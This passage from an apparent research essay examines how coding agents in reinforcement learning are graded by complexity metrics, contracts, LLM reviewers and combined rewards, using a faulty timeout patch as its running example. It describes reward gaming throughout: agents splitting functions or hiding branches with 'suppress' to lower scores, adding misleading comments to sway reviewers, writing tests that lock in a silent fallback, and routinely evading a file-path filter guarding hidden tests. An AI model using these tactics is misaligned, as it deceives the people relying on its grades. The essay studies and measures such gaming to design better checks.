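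Splitting a function can still be useful. Chapados and colleagues read the code behind 20 of the largest reductions and found that in 17 of them the model had divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately. The total number of branches in those three models' code on SlopCodeBench also fell by 14% to 21%. Splitting alone can't explain that, so some of the code did become simpler, but by far less than the erosion scores suggest.

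They expect simpler code to help in larger codebases, where complexity makes changes riskier, and say that current benchmarks are too small and too short to show this benefit. That could be right, and they propose testing it with a new benchmark made of long sequences of change requests. They also point out that many failures come from misread specifications and missed edge cases in code that is already simple. Larger codebases won't make complexity metrics any better at finding those faults, which include the one in the timeout patch.

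### Which metrics lose their meaning

Agents received the complexity reports as feedback during a run, along with advice not to create pointless wrappers or delete required behaviour. The model was not trained on the reports or rewarded for a lower score. Training an agent on the erosion index would give it a stronger incentive to split functions wherever that moves them under the limit, and no incentive to follow the advice unless the reward also enforced it.

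Erosion is probably the easiest of these metrics to game, because crossing a single threshold removes a function's whole mass from the numerator. A limit on each function's cyclomatic complexity has the same weakness. The total number of branches is harder to reduce by moving code around, but an agent can remove branches by leaving out input checks. It can also hide them from the tool:

```python
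def read_timeout(cfg):
    timeout = 30
    with suppress(Exception):
        timeout = int(cfg["timeout"])
    return timeout
```

This version still returns 30 for `"300s"`. Some tools don't count `with` as a branch, so they give this version a cyclomatic complexity of 1, the same as the correct one-line fix.

Halstead volume and line counts also reward leaving out checks and error messages. An agent can lower a duplication score by changing each copy just enough that the tool no longer detects it, which makes the copies harder to find when one needs repair.

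Optimizing one measure can make another worse. In an experiment by Chapados and colleagues on SlopCodeBench, giving models reports about untested lines increased erosion for three of the four models.

These metrics may still help identify code that will be hard to work on, since they are somewhat related to the effort that later changes take. Developers may also value readable code for its own sake. But as a proxy for latent defects, the metrics add little to code size, and an agent can change them without fixing the defects.

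### Checking the contract

Patel and colleagues' results suggest that a grader should look for changes in what a function accepts and how it fails. A contract puts those rules in writing. Preconditions describe the inputs a function accepts, postconditions describe what it must do with them, and invariants describe what must stay true throughout. For the timeout task, a useful contract would have three rules:

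- If the key is missing, return 30.
- If `int` accepts the value, return the resulting number.
- For any other value, raise the same error as before.

The faulty patch and the version with `suppress` both break the last rule. The agent can't pass the check by rewriting the handler or splitting the function unless the change restores the error, because the check depends on behaviour and not on how the code is arranged. The grader could check these rules with property-based tests that use the old function as the reference.

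The grader does need the user's request as input. Patel and colleagues count replacing `cfg["timeout"]` with `cfg.get("timeout", 30)` as a silent fallback. The one-line fix makes exactly that change, but here the user asked for it. A grader that treated every difference from the old code as drift would penalize the correct fix along with the faulty patch.

Someone also has to write the contract. In *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026), a language model writes it from the task description before any code exists, then checks it against the task without running a solution, so the model can't copy a bug from the agent's code into the contract. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tests whether model-written preconditions separate valid inputs from invalid ones and whether postconditions separate correct outputs from wrong ones, using mutants to help produce the test cases.

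Model-written contracts can be far too loose. *VERINA* (2025) gives an example in which the model's precondition was "true", so it accepted every input, including ones the task had ruled out. A strict precondition can also cause trouble. If the timeout contract requires only that the value be a valid integer, the function may do anything with an invalid value such as `"300s"` without breaking the contract, so the faulty patch would pass. To catch it, the contract must also specify what happens to invalid input.

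Such a check would probably catch only a minority of the failures that Patel and colleagues studied, since they could trace only about a fifth of them to any difference in the agent's earlier code. Its advantage over a complexity score is that, if the contract covers the right inputs, the agent would have to restore the old error handling to pass.

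## LLM code reviewers

An LLM reviewer is a language model that reads a code change and returns a score, a verdict or a list of faults. Like someone writing a contract for the timeout function, it can try to work out what the user wanted. It can compare the code with the request and notice that nobody asked for malformed timeouts to become 30. The best reviewers now find most of the known bugs in open-source changes. But reviewers can also reject a lot of correct code, and maintainers would probably leave most of the real faults that reviewers report unfixed for years.

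### From a review to a reward

The simplest reviewer takes the request and the code change and returns a verdict or a number, which the training program uses as the reward. A model that checks for bad input might give the timeout patch 3 out of 10, while one that checks only for the missing key might give it 9. A developer who sees only the number can't tell what the model checked.

A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria, which people or a model usually write for each task in advance. The reviewer decides whether the code meets each one, and the reward can then be

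*R* = *B* × Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the code meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that criterion. *B* is 0 if the code fails any criterion that the designer considers essential, and 1 otherwise. If one essential criterion is that malformed values must still raise an error, the faulty patch gets nothing. If the rubric says only that the code should handle errors sensibly, the result depends on the model's judgement again.

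A reviewer can also list specific faults, giving the line and an explanation for each. Some of the reported faults will be wrong, so a second model or a program tries to confirm each one, and only confirmed faults lower the reward. This protects sound code from some false alarms, but it can't catch faults that the first reviewer missed.

Some reviewers can also run the code. They get a copy of the whole project in an isolated environment, where they can call the old and new versions of `read_timeout` with `"300s"` and see that one raises an error and the other returns 30. They still have to decide which result the user would want, because the request doesn't mention malformed values.

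### Finding known bugs

Researchers usually test LLM reviewers on changes that introduced a bug somebody later fixed. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced SWE-bench issues back to the pull requests that caused them. They tested nine reviewers on 174 of these pull requests, and the best found about a third of the bugs.

An LLM reviewer did much better on a newer benchmark, CRBugBench. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes containing bugs from 98 open-source projects. In half of the changes, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half the bug had surfaced afterwards. The LLM reviewer could explore the project and run code, but it wasn't told that the change contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 included the bug among its top five findings for 79.6% of the changes where a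 human had caught it and 64.2% of those where it had surfaced after the merge.

The second group is more useful here because its bugs were latent defects that had survived review. The table shows how several models performed on it.

| Reviewer | Bug is the top finding | Bug is in the top five | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.2% | 64.2% | 6.8 | $3.38 |
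| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 | $1.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.6% | 49.0% | 3.6 | $2.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.0% | 47.8% | 3.5 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.4% | 33.4% | 3.5 | $0.14 |

GPT-5 mini found about a third of the bugs in both studies, so the higher scores on CRBugBench probably come mostly from newer models. But part of Opus 5's lead comes from reporting more findings. Its top finding identified the bug only slightly more often than Opus 4.8's, and it reported more than twice as many findings. A reward that subtracted points for every finding would also subtract them for any that were wrong or trivial.

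Reviewers did best when the bug was visible in the changed lines, as the timeout fault is. The odds of finding such a bug were 2.6 times as high as for one that required knowledge of other files, the project or the program's runtime behaviour. Reviewers did worse on large changes. The odds of finding a bug were also about half as high in bug fixes as in changes that added a feature, which is a problem for training because many of the tasks agents train on are bug fixes.

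Yang and colleagues also tested four of the models on 800 changes from two private repositories at a large company, where performance dropped by up to 25.5%. In these repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. Memorization may explain some of the rest, because the models could have seen the public projects and their later fixes during training. Developers who train agents on public projects can therefore expect a reviewer to do worse on code it has never seen.

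Results for security bugs vary even more. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other systems. The models detected between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. OpenAI's security-review tool lowered the detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it abstained, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

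A reviewer that can run code may still run it rarely. On CRBugBench, Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the others reading and searching. More thorough reviews cost more. Opus 5's average review took almost ten minutes and cost $2.97, so reviewing eight attempts at one task would cost about $24.

Every change in these benchmarks contains a known bug, so nobody can use them to measure how often a reviewer would flag a sound change, or to calculate an AUC. Pereira and colleagues came closest to measuring false alarms by counting how many comments were useful, meaning that they either identified the known bug or made some other valid suggestion. Of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% were judged useful, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs. Developers might be happy with such a reviewer, but it would be nearly useless for predicting defects.

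### Rejecting correct code

Measuring false alarms requires code known to be correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 short programming tasks. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether it met the written requirement.

Jin and Chen tried three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the verdict was no. The table shows the results for HumanEval, one of the three problem sets. The first number in each cell is the share of correct solutions that the model rejected, and the second is the share of faulty solutions that it accepted.

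| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |

Asking for more detail made GPT-4o reject nearly three quarters of the correct solutions. On another problem set, MBPP, its false alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. The effect was weaker for the other two models. Asking one of the smaller open models for an explanation alone reduced its false alarms. Still, all five models rejected more correct code with the full prompt than with the verdict-only prompt on all three problem sets.

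In practice, these false alarms would far outnumber the correct ones. About 4.5% of merged changes need a fix within 30 days. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same error rates on those merged changes, about 15% of the changes it rejected with the verdict-only prompt would be faulty, compared with about 12% with the full prompt, although the full prompt would miss almost no faulty changes. Real bugs are also harder to spot than the small faults in these exercises, so both percentages could be even lower.

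In 48.2% of the false alarms, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement. In the timeout task, a reviewer might invent the requirement that code must never crash on bad input, and reject the one-line fix because it stops with an error on `"300s"`. The faulty patch meets that requirement, so the reviewer's verdicts would train the agent to write the silent fallback.

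Even when the models correctly rejected a faulty solution, their explanations often misidentified the type of mistake, though they nearly always described what would go wrong for the user. GPT-4o got the type right for 59.1% of the faulty HumanEval solutions it rejected. Anyone designing a system that deducts reward only for confirmed faults therefore has to decide how much of the explanation must be correct for a fault to count as confirmed.

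Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms by testing the model's own fix. When the model rejected a solution, a program ran both the original and the proposed fix. If both passed and behaved the same, or if only the original passed, the program overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, the false alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of faulty solutions accepted rose slightly for most models.

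However, this method depends on the tests, which came from the benchmark and from GPT-4o. Suppose a reviewer correctly rejects the timeout patch and proposes the one-line fix. If no test contains a malformed value, both versions pass and return the same results, so the program wrongly overturns the rejection.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. It's hard to know, because the 2026 benchmarks of real code changes don't include any correct changes.

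### Do maintainers fix what reviewers find?

A finding can be correct without predicting a later fix. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) identified 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had agents search the old versions for bugs and compared the agents' findings with the bugs that maintainers had fixed.

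When an agent had to search a whole project at once, it found less than 1% of these bugs. Splitting the project into small groups of files raised that share about tenfold, but the best run still found only 20.8%. At most 8.1% of any run's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. With stronger models and longer reasoning, agents found more of the bugs mainly because they reported more findings overall, and the share of findings that matched barely changed.

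A panel of models tried to demonstrate each finding on a realistic input and confirmed that 84% of those that hadn't matched a fix were real bugs. Paina and colleagues also extrapolated the rate of past fixes beyond the 18 months and estimated that 21% to 27% of the findings would match a fix within ten years. More than two thirds of the valid bugs would therefore go unfixed for at least a decade.

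This is partly because agents and maintainers notice different bugs. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a kind of input the program should support, made up 8% of findings and 18% of fixes. Maintainers may mostly fix bugs that users run into, while an agent reading the code can find mistakes that nobody has triggered.

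For a reward based on expected defects, a valid finding should count for much less than one defect, because the average finding in this study had about a 7% chance of matching a fix within 18 months. The discount for new code might be smaller, because users have already found many of the important bugs in mature projects.

Evidence from everyday use is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company that used automated reviews. Developers acted on many comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. They also cite an experiment with expert developers in which reviews written by language models helped them find more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

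### What sways a verdict

Suppose the agent adds a comment to the timeout patch saying that the fallback for invalid values is deliberate. The code behaves as before, and the user never asked for the fallback. But a reviewer might treat the comment as evidence of what the project's maintainers want, particularly since real projects do contain comments explaining odd decisions. Yang and colleagues read a sample of reviews on which models had disagreed and found cases where the reviewer had trusted a misleading comment or description of the change. They didn't measure how often this happened.

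Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this kind of information more systematically. They asked models to choose between a good and a bad piece of code, then added one of twelve cues to the prompt without changing the code. The cues included claims of authority, remarks about length, the name of the model that wrote the code and a suggestion that one version improved on the other. Several consistently shifted the models' choices towards the version that the cue favoured. Irrelevant text had the largest effect on a GPT-based judge, lowering its accuracy at choosing between tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

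A cue raised accuracy when it pointed to the better code and lowered it when it pointed to the worse code. These effects can partly cancel out in an experiment, but they wouldn't in training, because the agent writes the comments and the description and can earn a higher reward by making both favourable to its own work.

Length can mislead a reviewer even without a cue in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which redundant code that didn't affect a program's behavior changed a judge's verdict.

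A model may also favour code or reviews written by a model from its own family, but the evidence for this is harder to interpret. Pereira and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judge the same review comments. Of the three judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the highest usefulness scores to OpenAI's models, but also to Google's, so it was probably just more lenient. The judges agreed much more on which reviewers improved than on the scores themselves, which is a reason not to change the judge partway through training.

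Using a reviewer from a different model family may also catch fewer missed defects than expected. In the study by Paina and colleagues, agents from different companies reported similar kinds of bugs, and all of them differed from the maintainers in the kinds they reported. If the coding agent and the reviewer overlook the same things, the reviewer will pass many of the agent's mistakes even if it has no bias toward that agent.

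A developer can remove some of these influences by hiding the author's identity and leaving the agent's description out of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating comparisons with the order of the two versions swapped. Removing comments is more questionable, since a reviewer may need them to understand the code. For the timeout patch, a better precaution would be to tell the reviewer that only the request and the original project count as evidence of what the user wants.

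### Training the reviewer

Developers can also train a reviewer to judge code more accurately. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trains a reviewer on 50,000 examples built from programming-contest problems. Each example contains two to five programs, only one of which passes every test. The reviewer has to pick that program without running any code, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. Random guessing would succeed about 32% of the time.

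They then tested the trained reviewers on code designed to mislead them. They made correct programs look worse and incorrect ones look better, using kinds of changes that earlier studies had found to bias judges. The reviewers hadn't seen these problems in training.

The best training method depended on the reviewer's size. The smallest reviewer, with 1.5 billion parameters, benefited most from learning from its own latest answers instead of a fixed set of old ones, while the largest, with 14 billion, benefited most from reasoning at length before answering. Training without the fresh answers worked nearly as well as the full method and used less than a fifth of the compute, but the full method was still worth using when the reviewer had to judge misleading code or programs written by stronger models.

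Venkatkrishna and colleagues also measured how well each reviewer ranked all the programs in a set, since picking the best one isn't enough for reinforcement learning. If six of eight attempts at the timeout task are faulty to different degrees, the reviewer has to rank those six by how faulty they are.

A reviewer trained to predict which program will pass the tests also misses the defects they miss, and more training data wouldn't fix this. It may even lose some of the general knowledge that would have led it to flag `except Exception`.

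### Judges of web pages under training

The best evidence about optimizing an agent against an LLM reviewer comes from training a model to build web pages. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team did this, using several judges as the reward. Ordinary tests work poorly for web pages because a page can run without errors and still look bad or have a menu that doesn't open.

The team's first judge read the source code, looked at screenshots and worked through a checklist averaging 25.9 items. Its ranking of eight models on 671 tasks correlated closely with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.905). But when comparing two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, but the judge, like a mutation score, seems much better at comparing models than at making the comparisons between individual outputs that training requires.

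A screenshot also shows a page in only one state. The team therefore built a judge that operates the page. One model reads the page's structure and plans a series of clicks, scrolls and key presses. A program performs them in a real browser and records what happens. Another model then scores the recording and the source code against the checklist. Planning every action in advance takes fewer model calls than choosing each action after the previous one, but the plan can't adapt if the page behaves unexpectedly.

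When the team trained against the judges that didn't operate the page, the agent learned to write longer and longer styling and scripting code, which raised its score. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the agent scored higher on test tasks. The interactive judge also had access to the source code, so its advantage probably came from testing whether features worked, since a long menu script earns little if the menu doesn't open.

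The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts, then trained a model on the chosen pages. This raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. The team later used the judge in training its Qwen3.7-Max model, so at least one laboratory has used such a reward in a released product.

For the timeout patch, the equivalent would be to make the reviewer call the function with several inputs before it gives a score, which would make the code's length and comments less important. But the web experiment measured how good the pages were when the agent finished them, and a page that works today can still be hard to change next year. The interactive judge also tests only the actions in its plan, so a form that silently accepts a malformed date could get full marks if the plan doesn't include entering one.

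### Grading by whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses maintainers' standards instead of a general judgement of quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also decided what a solution would need before they would merge it.

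These requirements become a rubric. Tests check behaviour, commands check formatting, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. The developer marks some criteria as blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, as in the formula above.

Some of the methods address problems with hidden tests. If an agent gives a function or constant a different name from the one in the developers' solution, a model adapts the tests to the agent's version. The sound timeout fix that failed for lack of a `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` constant would then pass. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original code and requires them to fail, to show that they cover the requested change. However, a test that pins the timeout fault by requiring `"300s"` to give 30 would also meet this requirement, because the original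 function raises an error.

The developers also test their rubrics by writing bad solutions that might pass and good solutions that might fail, then correcting the criteria. Lu and colleagues report that wrong solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-Bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. At its release, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the project. For example, when a request describes a bug that also exists in a similar piece of code, a thorough agent fixes it in both places. An agent that fixes only the reported bug leaves a latent defect, so the thoroughness criteria are the part of the benchmark most likely to predict later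 fixes.

Other criteria concern problems that may never happen. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send every warning through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker because the lines would go to different places if somebody later changed the function. This is a reasonable prediction by somebody who knows the project.

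Real merge decisions depend partly on how much a project trusts the agent. FrontierCode avoids this problem by applying the same criteria to every agent. But it still measures what maintainers would accept, and maintainers often accept code with latent defects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues linked some merges to later fixes, and Yang and colleagues found about as many bugs that surfaced after a merge as bugs that reviewers had caught before it.

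Maintainers may also reject a patch that has no defects. METR found that maintainers would merge only about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and some of the rejections were for style. A patch rejected for style may work for years, but a reward based on mergeability would still lower its score. This is sensible if the developer wants readable code, but it makes the score a less accurate forecast of defects.

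As with SWE-bench, nobody has merged the benchmark's solutions and counted the fixes they needed. Researchers could estimate how well the score predicts later fixes by having maintainers who don't know how old changes turned out write similar rubrics for them, then comparing the scores with the projects' later history. The result would depend on what the maintainers thought to include. A maintainer who had once traced slow requests to a mistyped timeout would probably make the error for `"300s"` a blocker, but one who had only read the request might leave it out.

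## Combining the checks and testing them against later outcomes

Each check described so far can miss the timeout fault, and an agent can raise its score on most of them without fixing anything. A developer would therefore want to use several checks. The rule for combining their scores into one reward matters because some rules let a good score on one check make up for a failure on another.

### Three ways to combine scores

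Suppose a grader scores each submission from 0 to 1 on four checks: the share of hidden tests it passes, the mutation score of the agent's own tests, a static-analysis score and an LLM reviewer's score. A weighted sum adds them up:

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the score on check *i* and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. A gate pays nothing unless the code passes every hidden test, and then makes deductions for the other three checks:

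*R* = *T* × (1 − Σ λᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)),

where *T* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, as in the earlier filter for analyser warnings, and λᵢ is the largest possible deduction for check *i*. The remaining rule pays the lowest of the four scores:

*R* = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄).

We can compare two submissions for the timeout task. The honest one is the one-line fix with only the visible test. That test kills two of three simple mutants, so the mutation score is 0.67. The analyser reports no problems. The reviewer gives the fix 0.6 because it penalises any function that can crash on bad input, although the task didn't require handling bad input.

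The polished submission still turns `"300s"` into 30. It catches `(KeyError, ValueError)`, so the analyser reports nothing. One of its tests requires `"300s"` to give 30, which raises the mutation score to 1. A comment describes the fallback as deliberate, and the reviewer gives the submission 0.9.

The table uses equal weights for the sum and λ = 0.1 for each deduction.

| Rule | Honest fix | Polished patch, no hidden test of a malformed value | Polished patch, one such test out of three |
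|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gate | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Without a hidden test of a malformed value, all three rules give the faulty patch a higher reward than the honest fix. With that test, only the gate rewards the honest fix more. Under the weighted sum, the faulty patch's high scores on the other checks outweigh the failed test. Giving the hidden tests 40% of the weight would be barely enough to reverse that result, but the right weight would be different for the next task. Under the lowest-score rule, the reviewer's one false alarm determines the honest fix's reward.

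Masud and colleagues favour gates over sums, but they found that fixed weighted sums were common in the work they surveyed. Papers rarely reported putting the scores on a comparable scale before adding them. Without that step, a score that varies a lot between attempts can dominate the reward even if its weight is small.

The gate also has drawbacks. A sound patch that fails one badly written test gets no reward, and if every attempt fails, the agent has nothing to learn from.

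### A gate used in training

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that Xiaomi used to train its MiMo models. In the main experiment, the agent made 16 attempts at each task, and only attempts that passed the tests earned a reward. A language model then read and compared all the attempts, running extra checks where reading the code was inconclusive. It scored the passing attempts on suitability of approach, precision, minimality, side effects and consistency with the project. The criteria penalize redundant fallback logic, so the model might well mark down the timeout handler.

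The grader's ranking gives each passing attempt a factor *f* between 0.2 and 1. The attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

*A* = (1 − *p*) × *f* / *f̄*,

where *p* is the share of attempts that passed and *f̄* is the average factor among them. Failing attempts get −*p*. Suppose four of eight attempts at the timeout task pass, two with the honest fix (*f* = 1) and two with the faulty handler (*f* = 0.4). Their advantages are 0.71 and 0.29, where tests alone would have given all four 0.5.

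Dividing by *f̄* keeps the total the same. When Dong and colleagues applied the discounts without this step, the average training run grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens within 30 steps, and test results became unstable. But the faulty handler still gets a positive advantage under this formula, so training still reinforces it, though less, even if the grader ranks every patch correctly.

After 28 training steps, the agent passed 62.2% of attempts on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 50.2% for an agent trained on test results alone. Claude Opus 5, which was not the training grader, also rated its code higher, at 4.03 out of 5 compared with 3.70. However, Claude Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the training grader, so it could miss the same defects. The study didn't follow the code after a merge.

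### Why extra checks help less than they seem to

Three checks that each miss 40% of defects would together miss only 0.4³ = 6.4%, if their misses were independent. They rarely will be. Suppose a quarter of all defects are silent fallbacks that none of the three can detect, and each check independently misses a fifth of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall, but together they miss

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 25.6%,

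four times as many as the simple multiplication suggests.

Training makes this worse. Suppose the agent starts with 100 faulty patches, of which 25 contain silent fallbacks that the checks miss. The checks catch nearly all of the other 75, so training reduces those to 5. Silent fallbacks make failed attempts pass, so the number of patches containing them grows to 60. The agent now writes 65 faulty patches instead of 100, but the checks miss 92% of them. The number of undetected faults has more than doubled, although the checks haven't changed.

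False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly flags 20% of sound changes, and those errors are independent, at least one of the three checks will flag 49% of sound changes. At the 4.5% defect rate used earlier, about 7% of the flagged changes would be faulty, compared with 12% for a single check.

A developer should therefore measure how many known defects every check misses, and choose checks that draw on different information. A hidden test for the missing key, a contract written from the request and a reviewer who sees only the request can all miss malformed values, because the request doesn't mention them. Comparing the new function with the old one uses information that the other three lack.

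Agents seem particularly bad at catching their own mistakes. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents each built software features in stages, extending their own code without seeing the hidden-test results. After an agent failed a stage, it never noticed the error in later stages in 94.9% of cases. Agents may have the same blind spots when checking code as when writing it, which could explain some of this, but their own tests also rarely rechecked earlier stages.

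### Follow-on work as a check

Another check, which takes more compute, is to delay the reward until a second agent has built on the code. The second agent attempts a later task from the same project, starting from the submitted code. It also attempts the task from the developers' version, as in the comparison by Patel and colleagues. If it succeeds less often from the submitted code, the first agent's reward goes down.

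For the timeout patch, the follow-on task could be to list every invalid setting when the program starts. The second agent might call each function that reads a setting and record the ones that raise an error. The list would include `"300s"` after the one-line fix but not after the faulty patch, where a hidden test fails unless the second agent notices the handler and repairs it. A follow-on task that only renamed the setting would probably not reveal the defect.

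The result is also noisy. If about half the attempts succeed, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of roughly √(0.5/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts from each version. With 160 attempts from each, the standard error is still 5.6 percentage points. The attempts from the developers' version are reusable, but every submission needs new ones.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures a longer sequence of changes. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with an old version of a Python project and work toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code without running any tests.

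After round *i*, the code's score is the share of the gap it has closed,

*a*ᵢ = (*n*ᵢ − *n*₀) / (*n*\* − *n*₀),

where *n*₀, *n*ᵢ and *n*\* are the numbers of tests passed by the starting code, the current code and the developers' later version. If the current code passes fewer tests than the starting code, the denominator is *n*₀, so breaking every test that originally passed gives −1. The overall score gives more weight to later rounds:

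EvoScore = Σ γⁱ*a*ᵢ / Σ γⁱ, with γ ≥ 1.

Suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 over three rounds because it keeps breaking its earlier work, while another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both average 0.6, but with γ = 2 their EvoScores are 0.47 and 0.73.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models released by early 2026. Most avoided regressions (changes that make a previously passing test fail) on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so on more than half. The study also found that two of the checks can give conflicting results on the same code. On tasks the models solved, 15 of the 20 scored better than the developers' code on Pylint, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that reflects complexity.

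EvoScore doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's earlier code, because an agent that can't handle the harder requirements will also score badly in later rounds. The architect also reads the failing tests, so the agents get information about their mistakes that they wouldn't have about latent defects.

Newer models do better but still often fail. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports scores above 80% on isolated tasks, but when agents had to keep developing the same code, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In *FeatureArc*, from October 2026, agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of whole features. Breaking old behaviour was much less of a problem than in *SWE-CI*. Among features whose new behaviour worked, only 3.3% had broken something that worked before.

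Some of the drop in *FeatureArc* occurs because a feature is complete only if every stage works. If agents passed each stage independently 62.7% of the time, they would complete only about a fifth of features of average length (3.6 stages). Wang and colleagues also found that agents implemented the next stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% after failing one, but this gap could arise because some features are harder than others.

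Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by having agents do the same later task twice, starting once from their own earlier code and once from the developers' code. They made 1,996 such comparisons, using 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code, and 14.0 points fewer when the code also had to pass all the tests for earlier tasks.

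Most of the damage came from faults that rerunning the earlier hidden tests would have found, with far less work than having agents attempt the next task. In two thirds of cases, the agent's own code failed earlier tests before the next task began. When the code passed them all and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did about as well starting from it as from the developers' code (a difference of +2.7 points, interval −0.5 to +6.1).

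This seems to conflict with Patel and colleagues' finding that agents did worse with agent-written code that had passed every available test. Their follow-on tasks always changed the functions that an agent had rewritten, whereas 39% of Pan and colleagues' later tasks didn't touch any file that the developers had changed in an earlier task. Follow-on tasks may be worth running only when the code has passed all the checks that use fewer resources and the task needs the functions the agent has just changed.

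An agent rewarded this way could also try to do the next task in advance. Pan and colleagues had to exclude later tasks that an agent's earlier changes had already solved. In training, such cases would reward the agent for adding features nobody had requested.

### Measuring gameability

To find out how much of a check's predictive validity survives training, a developer could run an experiment like this:

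1. Before training, measure how well the check predicts follow-up fixes to the agent's merged code.
2. Train one copy of the agent on hidden tests plus the check, and another for the same number of steps on hidden tests alone.
3. At regular intervals, give both copies new tasks. Score their submissions with the check used in training and with several held-back checks.
4. Merge a random sample from each copy after the usual review, without telling the reviewers which copy wrote what, and count the follow-up fixes over a fixed period.
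5. Read the submissions with the largest gains to see what changed.

If the score used in training rises while the held-back scores stay flat, the agent is probably gaming the check. If they all rise, the code may be better, or the checks may share a gap. Only the follow-up fixes can settle that. One way to express the result is

*G* = 1 − (actual reduction in defects) / (reduction predicted from the score),

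with both reductions measured against the copy trained on tests alone. Suppose the scores predict 20 fewer faulty changes per 1,000, but the follow-up fixes show only 4 fewer. Then *G* is 0.8, meaning that four fifths of the predicted improvement didn't happen.

The last measurement needs about 2,500 merged changes from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 45 to 30 faulty changes per 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level.

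The complexity-feedback experiment by Chapados and colleagues is a partial model, since they tracked hidden tests alongside the complexity scores but did no training. Two of their precautions would be just as useful in training. The first was a comparison group that got only general advice. For Claude Haiku 5.5 on SlopCodeBench, the advice alone lowered erosion by 0.383, far more than the measurements did. The second was stricter isolation of the hidden material, which the researchers adopted because agents routinely got around an earlier filter that checked commands for certain words in file paths.

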